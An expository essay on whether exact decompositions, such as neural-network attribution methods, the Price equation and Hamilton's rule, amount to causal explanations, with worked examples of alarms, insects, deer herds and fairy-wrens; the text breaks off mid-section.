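# When exact decompositions explain a model's behavior and when they only record it

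## What an exact decomposition says and what a causal explanation adds

An exact decomposition is an equation that splits a quantity into parts that sum to it by algebra or definition, whatever the data. For example, the Price equation in evolutionary biology splits the change in the average value of a trait in a population into two terms. Many methods split a neural network's output into shares, one for each piece of the input or each of the network's internal components. The shares add up exactly to the output, or to the output minus a reference value. Researchers in the field of interpretability use these methods to explain a network's behavior, such as why it turned down a loan application or continued a sentence with one word and not another.

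An exact sum is reassuring because it leaves no remainder. Whether the parts also explain anything depends on what one wants from an explanation.

### Neural networks in brief

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input features, and returns one or more numbers. The features might be an applicant's income and debts for a loan network, or pixel brightnesses for an image network. To compute its output, the network first computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, usually layer by layer. Because this is all arithmetic on a computer, anyone with full access to the network can read any activation, overwrite it, and rerun the rest of the computation.

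The gradient is the list of rates at which the output changes as each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. It describes the function right around one point, and the function may behave quite differently a little further away.

A language model is a neural network that takes in text split into tokens, which are words or word fragments, and returns a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. To turn the logits into probabilities, the computer raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so researchers often try to explain the difference between two logits, such as the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome". Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each component adds its output to a running sum called the residual stream. This sum is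 one source of exact decompositions.

### Identities and models

Suppose we define a household's saving as the income it does not spend. Then income equals spending plus saving for every household in every year. This equation is an identity because it is true by definition, so no bank statement could contradict it.

By comparison, Hooke's law is a scientific model that data can contradict. Under this law, the force of a stretched spring is proportional to the stretch, but a spring stretched far enough breaks, and the law no longer describes it.

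The terms of an identity can be informative even though their sum is guaranteed. Someone had to find out that a particular household spent 900 and saved 100, but the two amounts were bound to add up to its income. Likewise, the individual shares in a neural network's decomposition depend on the network and may carry information about it, but they would add up correctly even if the weights were random. A correct sum is therefore not evidence that anyone has understood the trained network. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) defines mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal workings, as a search for explanations that are, among other things, causal and falsifiable, and an identity alone is neither.

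### Causes as handles

One account of causation suits systems that a researcher can change directly. James Woodward, a philosopher, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, are among those who developed it. It starts from the idea that causes are "handles or devices for manipulating effects", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*.

The standard example is a barometer. Low air pressure makes the needle drop and also brings storms, so seeing the needle drop is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing it down yourself is not. Pearl writes the probability of a storm as P(storm | needle low) in the first case and P(storm | do(needle low)) in the second. Pushing the needle is an intervention, which sets a variable to a chosen value from outside, cuts it off from its usual causes, and lets everything downstream respond. In a system of equations, an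 intervention replaces that variable's equation with the chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged.

A causal model specifies which variables depend on which, precisely enough for us to work out what each intervention would do. On this view, a causal explanation of an outcome answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". The factors it cites must be relevant to the outcome. In an old example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them either. The explanatory relation must also continue to hold under at least some interventions, a property Woodward calls invariance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* points out that invariance comes in degrees: Hooke's law holds over a fairly narrow range of stretches,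 while Newton's law of gravitation holds for a vast range of masses and distances.

Perfectly correct algebra can destroy this kind of information. Take two equations:

Y = 2X  
Z = X + 3Y

Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X. If nobody intervenes on the system, the pair "Y = 2X, Z = 7X" fits every observation as well as the original pair does, so observations alone can't show which pair describes the real dependencies. Suppose X is 1 and someone sets Y to 0. If the original equations describe the real dependencies, Z falls from 7 to 1. If the rewritten ones do, Z stays at 7, because Y no longer appears in the equation for Z. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the general form of this case and concludes that the system that correctly predicts the effects of interventions is the one that represents the causal facts.

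The original equations also show why "the effect of X" is ambiguous. Raising X by 1 increases Z by 7 if Y is allowed to respond (the total effect), but by only 1 if Y is held at its original value (the direct effect).

Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs: seeing, intervening and imagining. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) illustrates seeing with the question of how often someone takes an aspirin when they have a headache, and imagining with whether the headache would have gone away had they taken one. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to language models in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. Observing activations establishes associations between components and behavior. Editing activations supports fairly modest claims about the average effect of those edits on some measure of behavior over a particular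 set of prompts. They complain that causal interpretations in the field often go beyond the evidence.

It isn't obvious where exact decompositions belong on this ladder. Some are arithmetic on a single unaltered run of a network. Others combine the results of several altered runs, so they use data from interventions, though their terms still add up because of algebra.

### An alarm with two switches

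An alarm sounds only if two switches are both on. If x1 and x2 are the states of the switches, with 1 for on and 0 for off, the alarm's output is f = x1·x2. Both switches are now on, so f = 1. How much of that 1 should we attribute to each switch?

The share of the output that a method assigns to an input is an attribution. The reference input that the method compares against is the baseline, here both switches off, where the output is 0. Many methods impose a requirement known as completeness: the attributions must sum to the output minus the baseline output. For the alarm that means

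a1 + a2 = f(1,1) − f(0,0) = 1,

which is one equation with two unknowns. The split (1, 0) satisfies it, and so do (0, 1) and (1/2, 1/2). So does (5, −4), on which the second switch was working hard to keep the alarm quiet. All of these are exact, and there are infinitely many more.

If we intervene by turning off either switch while the other stays on, the alarm stops, so each switch makes a difference of 1. The two differences sum to 2, twice the output to be explained, because both switches are necessary and each difference counts the same sound.

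Splitting the credit evenly between the two switches does not predict what happens when someone flips one. The case for an even split is that the switches play identical roles, so there is no reason to favor either. Shapley values, a method from game theory, give (1/2, 1/2) because they require this sort of fairness, which is an extra premise about how to divide credit. In the third of three ways to build the alarm, each switch rings its own bell at half volume.

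| Wiring | Both on | Only switch 1 on | Only switch 2 on | Differences made | Their sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed: x1·x2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Either enough: x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Separate bells: x1/2 + x2/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1 |

The split (1/2, 1/2) is exact for all three, but it is not enough to predict whether turning off one switch would silence the alarm, halve it or leave it unchanged. Each switch's share matches the effect of turning it off only when the switches ring separate bells.

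Even the difference a switch makes can depend on the other switch. When both switches are needed, the first makes a difference of 1 if the second is on and none if it is off. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a causal effect relative to background circumstances, which must include the values of the other causes whenever causes combine non-additively.

### When shares of a joint effect make sense

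Geneticists debated a version of this problem long before it was applied to neural networks, when they asked how much of a trait, such as height, comes from genes and how much from environment. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that this question has no answer when the causes interact. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting the bricks he laid. But if one of them only prepares mortar while his partner does all the bricklaying, comparing the amount of mortar in the wall with the amount of brick doesn't tell us how much of the wall each man built.

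The usual way around this was to divide up the trait's variation instead of the trait itself. Analysis of variance writes an individual's deviation from the population average as the sum of four parts: the average deviation of people with the same genes, the average deviation of people in the same environment, an interaction term for whatever those two miss, and an error term for the rest. Lewontin called this equation "completely tautological". The last two parts are defined as whatever is left over, so the two sides are always equal. A claim that could be false would have to give the trait as a function of actual conditions, such as temperature.

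His deeper complaint was that the shares describe a population and not a causal relation. In the alarm that needs both switches, suppose each switch is on half the time, independently of the other. The variance of the output (its average squared deviation from the mean) is 3/16, and analysis of variance divides it into 1/16 for the first switch, 1/16 for the second and 1/16 for their interaction. If the second switch is instead on 90% of the time and the wiring stays the same, the first switch's share rises from a third to about 82%, and the second switch and the interaction get about 9% each.

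Removing a source of variation can also increase the total variance. In the half-and-half case, fixing the second switch permanently on makes the alarm sound half the time, which raises the variance from 3/16 to 4/16. Lewontin made the same point about genes and environments. He thought it mattered a great deal in practice, because people were treating heritability (roughly, the genetic share of the variance) as a limit on what better conditions could achieve. A trait can have a heritability of 100% and still change completely with a simple change of environment, which is how some inborn errors of metabolism can be cured.

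Lewontin allowed an exception for causes that simply add, so that a change in one makes the same difference whatever the other is doing. The shares then do reflect the underlying relation, and the mix of cases in the population no longer matters. This is true of the bricklayers and the separate bells. Lewontin objected to assuming additivity as a first approximation, as people often do, because such an approximation is good only near the point around which it is made and so does not justify extrapolation. Finding that the interaction part is small in one population doesn't help much either, since a narrow range of environments can hide interactions that are large over the full range. He also had data from fruit flies raised at three temperatures, in which the survival curves of different genotypes crossed repeatedly.

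In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober compared the biological case with one from Newtonian physics. When gravity and an electrical force act on a particle at the same time, each contributes the acceleration it would produce alone, and these components add up to the actual acceleration. We can't divide a single plant's height between genes and environment in this way, because neither produces a plant without the other.

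One can still ask which factor accounts for more of the variation across a field of plants. Northcott accepts in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) that this population-level question can have an answer, but argues in another paper that analysis of variance is the wrong tool for measuring the strength of causes.

When the parts of a neural network don't interact and their contributions to the output add, each part's share also predicts how the output would change if that part were removed. But much of a network's power comes from non-additive operations, so additivity has to be tested in each case.

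### Three questions for any decomposition

Arithmetic can check whether the terms of a decomposition add up to the quantity being decomposed. A mismatch points to an approximation or a bug, and a match means that the terms were accounted for correctly.

To find out what would change if a part were altered, researchers need to intervene or use a causal model that someone has already tested with interventions. They also need to specify which alterations and inputs the answer covers, and what the other parts are doing. For the alarm, a table with four rows gives the complete answer. A network with 100 on-off features would need 2^100 rows, so in practice researchers sample a few and hope that the pattern holds for the rest.

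A mechanism describes the parts and steps between a cause and its effect in a way that lets us predict the results of intervening on them. Two alarms can respond identically to all four settings of their two switches and still work differently inside. One might run a single wire through both switches, so that current flows only when both are closed. The other might send a separate signal from each switch to a chip that counts the signals and sounds the alarm at two. Flipping the switches will never distinguish these designs, but opening the box and cutting a wire might. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a randomized trial can establish that a drug causes recovery without revealing how the drug works.

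Philosophers still disagree about how much detail a mechanistic explanation needs. The Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse includes channels opening and closing in the cell membrane, but not the molecular machinery that opens and closes them. Carl Craver considers it a mere "mechanism sketch" for that reason, while others hold that leaving out detail can make an explanation better. Neural networks give some reason to doubt that more detail is always better, because a complete list of a network's arithmetic steps is available from the start and hardly anyone would accept it as an explanation.

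## How the Price equation splits evolutionary change

In 1970 George Price published an equation for how a trait's average value changes from one generation to the next. Biologists usually read one of its two terms as the effect of natural selection and the other as the effect of imperfect inheritance.

The Price equation separates two kinds of change in an average, which *The Price Equation Since Price* (Mann, 2025) illustrates with a shopper choosing apples. If she takes only the good ones, the apples in her basket are better on average than those in the shop, although no apple has changed. If she also bruises the apples as she handles them, their average quality falls because the apples themselves get worse.

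### Deriving the equation

Suppose each parent in a population has a trait value z and leaves w offspring, which biologists call its fitness. Let z' be the average trait value among that parent's offspring, and let d = z' − z. Every offspring counts toward its own parent's z', even if it looks more like another parent's young. Exp and a bar over a letter both mean the average over all parents. The covariance, Cov(x, y) = Exp(x·y) − x̄·ȳ, is positive when parents with a high x tend to have a high y.

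To get the average over the offspring, we weight each parent's z' by its number of offspring:

offspring mean = Exp(w·z') / w̄

Since z' = z + d, this equals

Exp(w·z) / w̄ + Exp(w·d) / w̄

Subtracting the parents' mean, z̄, gives the change:

Δz̄ = [Exp(w·z) − w̄·z̄] / w̄ + Exp(w·d) / w̄

The bracket is the covariance of w and z, so

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + Exp(w·d) / w̄

This is the Price equation. The covariance is the selection term, and the fitness-weighted average of d is the transmission term. The derivation used only the definitions of a weighted average, of d and of covariance, so the equation holds for any set of numbers in which at least one individual leaves offspring. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) points out that it doesn't even assume that fitness is a linear function of the trait.

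### Two parents and three exact splits

Take two insects that reproduce without mating. One has a wing spot 1 mm wide and leaves three offspring whose spots average 0.8 mm. The other has no spot and leaves one spotless offspring. In symbols, z = (1, 0), w = (3, 1), z' = (0.8, 0) and d = (−0.2, 0). The parents average 0.5 mm and the four offspring average 2.4/4 = 0.6 mm, so the mean rises by 0.10 mm.

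Mean fitness is 2, so the relative fitnesses are 1.5 and 0.5. The selection term is 1.5/2 − 0.5 = 0.25. The transmission term is the average of −0.6 and 0, divided by the mean fitness of 2, which gives −0.15.

Fitness appears in both terms, which has led some biologists to prefer another form. Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change* (2020), obtain it by splitting the transmission term:

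Exp(w·d) / w̄ = Cov(w/w̄, d) + d̄

We can then merge the two covariances, because z + d = z', or leave them separate.

| Form of the equation | Split of the 0.10 |
|---|---|
| Cov(w/w̄, z) + Exp(w·d)/w̄ | 0.25 − 0.15 |
| Cov(w/w̄, z') + d̄ | 0.20 − 0.10 |
| Cov(w/w̄, z) + Cov(w/w̄, d) + d̄ | 0.25 − 0.05 − 0.10 |

All three forms are exact. The merged form keeps fitness out of its last term, but its covariance contains z', which depends on transmission. Okasha and Otsuka conclude that the symbols in a term are a poor guide to its causal meaning.

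*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives the equation in a way that makes it easier to see why there is more than one split. A population's mean is a sum of products, each a frequency times a trait value. Selection changes the frequencies, and transmission changes the values. Each product is like the area of a rectangle whose width and height both change. Part of the change in area is the corner where the two changes overlap, and the algebra allows us to count that corner with either one. In the insect example, this overlap is −0.05, which Price's original form counts under transmission and the merged form counts under selection.

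### Removing one cause at a time

Okasha and Otsuka therefore ask what would have happened without each cause. To remove transmission bias, they set d to zero for every parent and leave fitness unchanged. To remove selection, they give every parent the average fitness and leave z and d unchanged. For the insects, this gives four cases.

| | Spots shrink in transmission | Offspring match parents |
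|---|---|---|
| Broods of 3 and 1 | +0.10 | +0.25 |
| Broods of 2 and 2 | −0.10 | 0 |

Without transmission bias, the mean would have risen by 0.25 instead of the actual 0.10, so transmission bias made a difference of −0.15. Without selection, the mean would have fallen by 0.10, so selection made a difference of 0.20. These two differences sum to 0.05, but the actual change was 0.10.

As with the alarm that needs both switches, the causes interact. The shrinking happens only in the spotted parent's family, and selection makes that family larger, so the shrinking affects more offspring. Each difference includes this interaction of −0.05, so adding them counts it twice. In general, the two differences add up to the total change only if Cov(w/w̄, d) is zero. Okasha and Otsuka expect this covariance to be roughly zero in large populations where everyone leaves offspring and transmission bias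 comes only from mutation and chance. That is less likely with meiotic drive, in which a gene gets into more than its fair share of eggs or sperm, because such genes often also reduce their carriers' survival.

The calculation depends on the causal assumption that fitness influences neither the trait nor its transmission. Suppose instead that the spots shrink because young in large broods get less food, and that they would have averaged 0.9 mm in a brood of two. With equal broods, the mean would then have fallen by 0.05 to 0.45, so selection would have made a difference of 0.15 rather than 0.20. The observed data are the same in both cases. Okasha and Otsuka consider their assumption biologically realistic, but they stress that without it or a similar one, the question of how much selection contributed has no definite answer.

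They need it even though they have so far defined selection only as any association between the trait and fitness. Sober calls this "selection of" a trait. "Selection for" a trait requires the trait to cause the difference in fitness. Spotted insects might leave more offspring only because they live where there is more food, and the covariance would be the same as if their spots caused the difference.

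Another difficulty is that d has no observed value for a parent without offspring. Price set it to zero by convention. The choice doesn't affect his form of the equation, which multiplies d by a fitness of zero, but it does affect the difference made by selection. Suppose a parent with a 1 mm spot leaves two offspring averaging 0.8 mm, and a parent with a 0.5 mm spot leaves none. The difference made by selection is 0.15 mm under Price's convention, and 0.20 mm if the missing offspring would also have had spots a fifth smaller than their parent's. Okasha and Otsuka think that, for causal purposes, d should be based on the spots the offspring would have had, which nobody can observe.

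### Fast deer in herds

Price also extended his equation to populations divided into groups. If the groups are of equal size, and W and Z are a group's average fitness and average trait value, then

Cov(w, z) = Cov(W, Z) + average of Cov(w, z) within each group

The between-group term looks like a measure of group selection, and Price and the biologist W. D. Hamilton took it to be one. The split is useful for thinking about altruism. The between-group term is positive because groups with more altruists do better, while the within-group term is negative because altruists do worse than the non-altruists in their own group.

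But the between-group term can be positive even when group membership doesn't affect an individual's fitness. For example, suppose eight deer live in two herds of four. Four deer are fast (z = 1) and leave three offspring each, and four are slow (z = 0) and leave one each, whichever herd they live in. Offspring are as fast as their parents. Dividing each term by the mean fitness of 2 gives its contribution to the change in average speed.

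| Fast deer in the two herds | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 and 1 | 0.0625 | 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| 4 and 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Moving deer between herds can raise the between-group share from 0 to 100%, even though each deer's fitness still depends only on its own speed. A herd of fast deer does well because its members are fast. The biologist George Williams called this a "fortuitous group benefit", as opposed to an adaptation that evolved because it helped the group. The between-group term can also be zero when there are real group effects, because, as Okasha and Otsuka note, individual-level and group-level effects can cancel.

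One remedy is contextual analysis, which regresses each individual's fitness on both its own trait and its group's average, and counts only the group average's additional effect as group selection. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating by males, used this method because the Price split can count a by-product of individual selection as group selection. In the deer example, contextual analysis would find no group effect whenever the herds' composition allowed it to separate the effect of a deer's own speed from that of its herd's average speed. It could not separate them with four fast deer in one herd and four slow deer in the other, because each deer's speed would equal its herd's average.

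### From an identity to a prediction

Nobody can calculate the right side of the Price equation before observing the left side. Filling in w and z' requires counting and measuring the offspring, and once we have done that, we can just take their average. Critics who call the equation a tautology have something like this in mind. Okasha and Otsuka compare dividing the change between selection and transmission to asking where the money in a purse came from. Sorting the money into coins and bills would not answer that question.

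To predict a change, they start from a causal model, adapting a diagram from Frank (1997), in *The Price Equation, Fisher's Fundamental Theorem, Kin Selection, and Causal Analysis*:

w ← z → z'

The parent's trait influences its fitness and, separately, its offspring's trait. Now fit a straight line that predicts z' from z. Its slope, Cov(z, z')/Var(z), is the heritability, written h². The selection differential, S = Cov(w/w̄, z), is the same quantity as the selection term in Price's original form. Putting the line into the merged form gives

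Δz̄ = S·h² + Cov(leftover w, leftover z') + d̄

where the leftovers are whatever the parent's trait doesn't account for in its fitness and in its offspring. So far this is still an identity. The empirical step is to assume that the last two terms are zero, which leaves the breeder's equation:

Δz̄ = S·h²

If a breeder chooses plants that average 10 cm above the population mean, and the heritability is 0.4, the next generation should be 4 cm taller. The breeder can work this out before sowing any seeds, using a heritability measured in earlier generations.

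The prediction can also be wrong. For the two insects, S is 0.25 and h² is 0.8, so the breeder's equation predicts a rise of 0.20. The actual rise was half that, because d̄ was −0.10 rather than zero. Okasha and Otsuka add that the equation will rarely match the data from a finite population exactly, even when the causal graph is right, because the leftovers are independent only on average. They still value it because it applies to generations that nobody has observed yet. This requires invariance, meaning that the causal structure stays the same while the traits change.

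S and h² multiply to give the change, as two links in one causal path, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the 4 cm comes from selection and how much from heritability. They can still represent distinct causes. In this model, equalizing fitness would set S to zero without changing h², and removing the differences among offspring would set h² to zero without changing S. Being able to change each one separately is better evidence of separate causal roles than having separate symbols, though it depends on the graph being correct.

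*Fundamental Theorems of Evolution* (Queller 2017) states a closely related requirement in terms of genes. Once we account for the trait's effect on fitness, the genes behind the trait must have no further association with fitness. This fails if the same genes influence another trait that is also under selection. Breeders are well placed to meet the requirement because they choose which plants reproduce by looking at the trait, which makes it the cause of fitness, but the requirement may not hold in natural populations.

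*The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption with data on 3,808 superb fairy-wren nestlings from 26 breeding seasons in Canberra. About 40% of the young birds died in the four weeks after leaving the nest, and heavier nestlings were more likely to survive. If weight alone caused the differences in survival, the inherited part of weight should predict survival as strongly as weight itself. The slope was 0.108 (95% interval 0.036 to 0.187) for measured weight but −0.025 (−0.19 to 0.107) for the inherited part, which was estimated from a family tree of up to 13 generations. Weight and survival also rose and fell together within and between years, which suggests that good conditions improved both. The intervals overlap, so weight may still have some effect. But the selection term was positive whether or not weight affected survival, because it reflects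 only the fact that the survivors were heavier.

Okasha and Otsuka give a hypothetical case in which the causal reading fails completely. A gene makes its carriers more fertile and also makes them wander into an area with high radiation. The radiation kills some of them and causes mutations in the offspring of others, so the wandering affects both fitness and transmission. Fencing off the area would change the selection differential, the heritability and the transmission bias together, so these quantities don't represent separate mechanisms here. We could still calculate every term of the Price equation, and the terms would still sum to the total evolutionary change.

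### Glymour's objections

The philosopher Clark Glymour disputes parts of this account in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation* (2026). He argues that latent common causes, which are unobserved factors that influence two variables at once, make the effects impossible to estimate. He objects that Okasha and Otsuka give reasons to apply the equation to systems with such causes, but then set the causes aside for "simplicity".

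They do set the leftover covariance to zero for simplicity, which matters for the breeder's equation. If rich territories increase both the number and the size of offspring, part of the change comes through a path that S·h² omits. *Causal Modeling of Selection in Evolution* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to expect such complications. It shows that repeated selection can make the heritable factors behind different traits statistically dependent even when they started out independent. In an evolved population, then, genes for the trait under study may well be associated with genes for other traits that affect fitness, which is the situation Queller warns about.

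The objection is weaker against the two-parent calculation. If brood size itself has no effect on offspring spots, an unobserved cause of both would not change the result of equalizing the broods. Selection in the modest sense would still make a difference of 0.20, although we couldn't say that the parents' spots were responsible. Okasha and Otsuka's radiation example also shows that they don't overlook confounding altogether.

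Glymour also considers their counterfactual account poorly warranted. I think this is right for members of the parental generation who have no offspring, because the answer depends on offspring that never existed. Where everyone reproduces, the counterfactual can be close to an experiment. For some species, researchers could move eggs between nests to equalize the broods and see whether the young develop differently. The assumption can be tested, but the equation provides no support for it.

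Glymour instead proposes taking the partial derivatives of the right side of the equation, which make up its gradient. All three forms are the same function of w, z and d, so they have the same derivatives, and we no longer need to choose between them. But derivatives describe small changes. In the insect example, the derivative with respect to the spotted parent's fitness is 0.05 per offspring. Cutting that parent's brood from three to one also equalizes the broods. Extrapolating from the derivative predicts that this cut will lower Δz̄ by 0.10, but the actual drop is 0.20.

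We also have to decide which variables stay fixed while one changes. Frank's 2026 paper treats this choice as the point where causal assumptions enter an otherwise algebraic split. Suppose the spotted parent's spot were slightly wider. If d stays fixed, its offspring inherit the extra width, and Δz̄ rises by 0.25 for each millimeter added. If z' stays fixed, the offspring don't inherit it, and Δz̄ falls by 0.5 per millimeter because only the parents' average has gone up. We would need an experiment on inheritance to find out which derivative applies.

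## Is the Price equation a tautology, and does it matter?

Biologists on both sides of the argument about the Price equation have called it a tautology. They disagree about whether that is a reason to stop using it.

### The critics and Frank's reply

In *SuperCooperators* (2011), the mathematical biologist Martin Nowak and the science writer Roger Highfield complained that biologists use the equation in place of a model, and so believe they have modeled a system when they have only rewritten its data. Answers then seem to appear, they wrote, "like rabbits from a magician's hat". A year later, the economist Matthijs van Veelen and three colleagues compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one goal more than your opponent, which is true of every match but doesn't help a coach decide how to play.

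Van Veelen had been making this kind of criticism since 2005. A theorist starts with assumptions and works out what follows from them, while an empirical researcher starts with data and asks which assumptions they support. In van Veelen's view, Price's original paper wavered between the two. The equation alone isn't enough for either task, because it contains no assumptions about what affects fitness and it fits all possible data.

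In *The Generalized Price Equation*, van Veelen (2024) gives an example with two parents, one that carries a gene and leaves two offspring and one that lacks the gene and leaves none. Dividing the covariance of fitness with the gene by the gene's variance gives a slope of 2, and the Price equation correctly gives the rise in the gene's frequency from 1/2 to 1. But we can't conclude that the gene adds two offspring, since with only two parents the difference could easily be luck. This is true even though the two parents are the entire population, because a complete record of who left how many offspring can still be very little evidence of what the gene does.

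Frank (2012) replied to the critics in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*. He had called the equation a mathematical tautology himself in 1995, and believed he was the first to do so. He had also asked which problems it can solve that other methods cannot, and answered "of course, none". This doesn't embarrass him, because much of mathematics consists of writing the same thing in different ways. Some rewritings make a calculation easier or reveal a connection, and others are useless. Price likewise meant his equation mainly for deriving general relations and clarifying how selection works, not for numerical calculation.

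Frank cares most about the connections he calls invariances. Populations can differ in many details and still undergo the same amount of selection. The two insects in the previous section, with spots of 1 mm and 0 and broods of three and one, had a selection term of 0.25. Two insects with spots of 2 mm and 0 and broods of five and three have the same selection term, because weaker selection acts on a larger difference. Frank admits that such statements may seem to amount only to "the outcome is the outcome", but he thinks the deepest scientific insights come from learning which details don't matter.

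Frank's invariance means that many different populations share one value of a sum, whereas Woodward's requires a relation to continue to hold when someone changes the conditions. Frank's invariance shows which differences cancel out of the total, but not what would happen to the total if we altered the broods or the spots.

Frank also credits Price's split into between-group and within-group parts with laying the foundation for modern work on group selection, though he grants that biologists could have developed that work in other ways. This is a reasonable argument that the equation helps people think, but the deer herd example shows that the same split can mislead.

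### Why the equation cannot be run forward

A common complaint about the Price equation is that it can't predict evolution over several generations, a limitation biologists call dynamic insufficiency. The equation gives the average trait of the offspring, but to apply it again, we need to know how many offspring each of them will have and what traits that next generation will have.

Even with a fixed rule for fitness, we can't predict the next generation's average from the current average alone. The two insects had four offspring, whose spots averaged 0.6 mm. Suppose an insect with a spot of z mm leaves 1 + 2z offspring on average, and from now on offspring match their parents exactly. The selection term is then 2·Var(z)/w̄, so we also need the variance of the spots. If the three spotted offspring all have 0.8 mm spots, the average will rise by 0.11 mm in the next generation. If their spots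 measure 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 mm, it will rise by 0.13 mm. We could write a second Price equation for the variance, but that would require a measure of how lopsided the distribution is, and so on.

A model that specifies the whole distribution, along with the rules for fitness and inheritance, can run for any number of generations, whether or not we write its calculations in Price's notation. Frank argued in 1995 that dynamic sufficiency is a property of the assumptions someone brings to a problem, not of the equation. In 2012 van Veelen and his colleagues made nearly the same point as a correction to Frank, who objected that they were repeating his own argument. So the two sides don't really disagree about this complaint.

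### Two versions of Hamilton's rule

The dispute has had its largest consequences for Hamilton's rule, the best-known account of how altruism evolves. According to the rule, natural selection favors a behavior that costs the actor c offspring and gives the recipient b offspring if

rb > c

Here r is relatedness, roughly how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to share the actor's gene for the behavior. For full siblings r is 1/2, so a gene for giving up one offspring so that a sibling can have three more would spread, because 1/2 × 3 is greater than 1.

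In 2010 Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson wrote in *Nature* that Hamilton's rule "almost never holds". The following year, 137 researchers signed a reply saying that the three had misunderstood evolutionary theory. Birch argues in *Hamilton's rule and its discontents* (2013) that the two camps had different rules in mind.

In what he calls the special version, costs and benefits are payoffs in a game. Cooperating costs a player C and gives the other player B. If a fraction f of the population cooperates, cooperators meet other cooperators with probability R + (1 − R)f, and defectors meet cooperators with probability (1 − R)f. Subtracting the average payoffs shows that cooperators do better by RB − C, which gives Hamilton's rule. But now suppose that when two cooperators meet, each also receives an extra payoff D, which may be negative. Cooperators then do better only if

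RB − C + (R + (1 − R)f)·D > 0

and the special version can give the wrong answer. Non-additive effects like this are widespread in insect societies and colonies of microbes, so Birch considers it fairly uncontroversial that the special version often fails.

The general version is based on a regression. Let g be an individual's own genetic value for the behavior and g′ its partner's, and fit the equation

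w = constant − c·g + b·g′ + leftover

by making the sum of the squared leftovers as small as possible. Let r be the slope of the line that predicts g′ from g. Substituting all this into the Price equation gives

selection term = (rb − c)·Var(g) / w̄

The variance and the mean fitness are both positive, so selection favors the behavior exactly when rb > c. This holds however the individuals interact, as long as the regression can be fitted. In *Kin Selection and Its Critics*, Birch and Okasha (2015) add a third, approximate version that assumes weak selection.

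### What the general rule gives up

An example from Birch shows the drawback of this generality. Cooperating brings the cooperator 2 (so C is −2) and its partner 4, but two cooperators who meet lose 8 each. These payoffs are the same throughout the table, and I calculated b and c from his formulas.

| Relatedness | Cooperators | b | c | rb − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 10% | 1.92 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
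| 0.50 | 10% | 1.07 | 0.93 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | 50% | 0 | 2 | −2 |

Selection favors cooperation in the first population. Raising relatedness to 0.5 lowers rb − c to −0.40, because cooperators then meet each other more often and lose 8 each time. Someone who had measured b and c in the first population and treated them as fixed would have expected rb − c to rise to 0.88. Selection also turns against cooperation as cooperators become more common. The general rule gives the right sign in every row, but only after someone recalculates b and c for that row.

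Nowak and his colleagues concluded that the general version has no explanatory power. One of their reasons was that it is always true, but Birch thinks this reason fails. Biologists who explain something with the general version are also claiming that b and c measure causal effects, and that claim can be false.

He takes the loss of prediction more seriously. If we know how b and c depend on the payoffs, we can again predict the effect of a change in relatedness, but we lose generality, because the formulas for this game don't carry over to games with three players or with different roles.

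Whether the general rule still explains anything then depends on what explanations are for. If they are for predicting the effects of interventions, the rule does badly. But some philosophers hold that we also explain very different processes by unifying them under a single description, and the inequality rb > c does describe every process in which selection favors a social behavior.

Birch raises a difficulty with this defense. If generality is all we want, we can use a simpler rule, that selection favors a behavior whenever the slope of fitness on genetic value is positive. This rule is just as exact and general, and it has no term for the partner. He answers that we can interpret the coefficients in Hamilton's rule as causal effects in many more cases, including this game, if we are willing to credit half of the extra payoff to each partner.

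He finds that assumption plausible, but the same kind of even split failed to predict what happens when someone flips one of the alarm's switches. In the table, b gives the effect of a partner's cooperation as 1.92, 1.07 or 0, depending on the population. Yet in all three populations, a cooperating partner raises a defector's payoff by 4 and lowers a cooperator's by 4.

### One identity for every model

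Van Veelen, in *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (2025), shows that the choice is much wider than two or three rules. He summarizes an individual's relevant genes in a p-score between 0 and 1. Choose any statistical model that predicts fitness from the p-score, provided that it includes a constant and a term proportional to p. Fit it by least squares, and let ŵ be the fitness it predicts for each individual. Then

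w̄·Δp̄ = Cov(ŵ, p) + Exp(w·d)

where d is now the change in p-score between parent and offspring. The only difference from Price's equation is that ŵ has replaced w in the covariance. This is harmless because of a standard property of least squares: the errors have zero covariance with every term in the fitted model. Actual fitness is ŵ plus an error, and the error adds nothing to the covariance with p. The equation is therefore exact even when the model fits terribly.

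Each model gives its own version of the equation. If offspring have the same p-scores as their parents, a linear model (Model A) and a quadratic one (Model B) give

A: w̄·Δp̄ = β1·Var(p)  
B: w̄·Δp̄ = β1·Var(p) + β2·Cov(p, p²)

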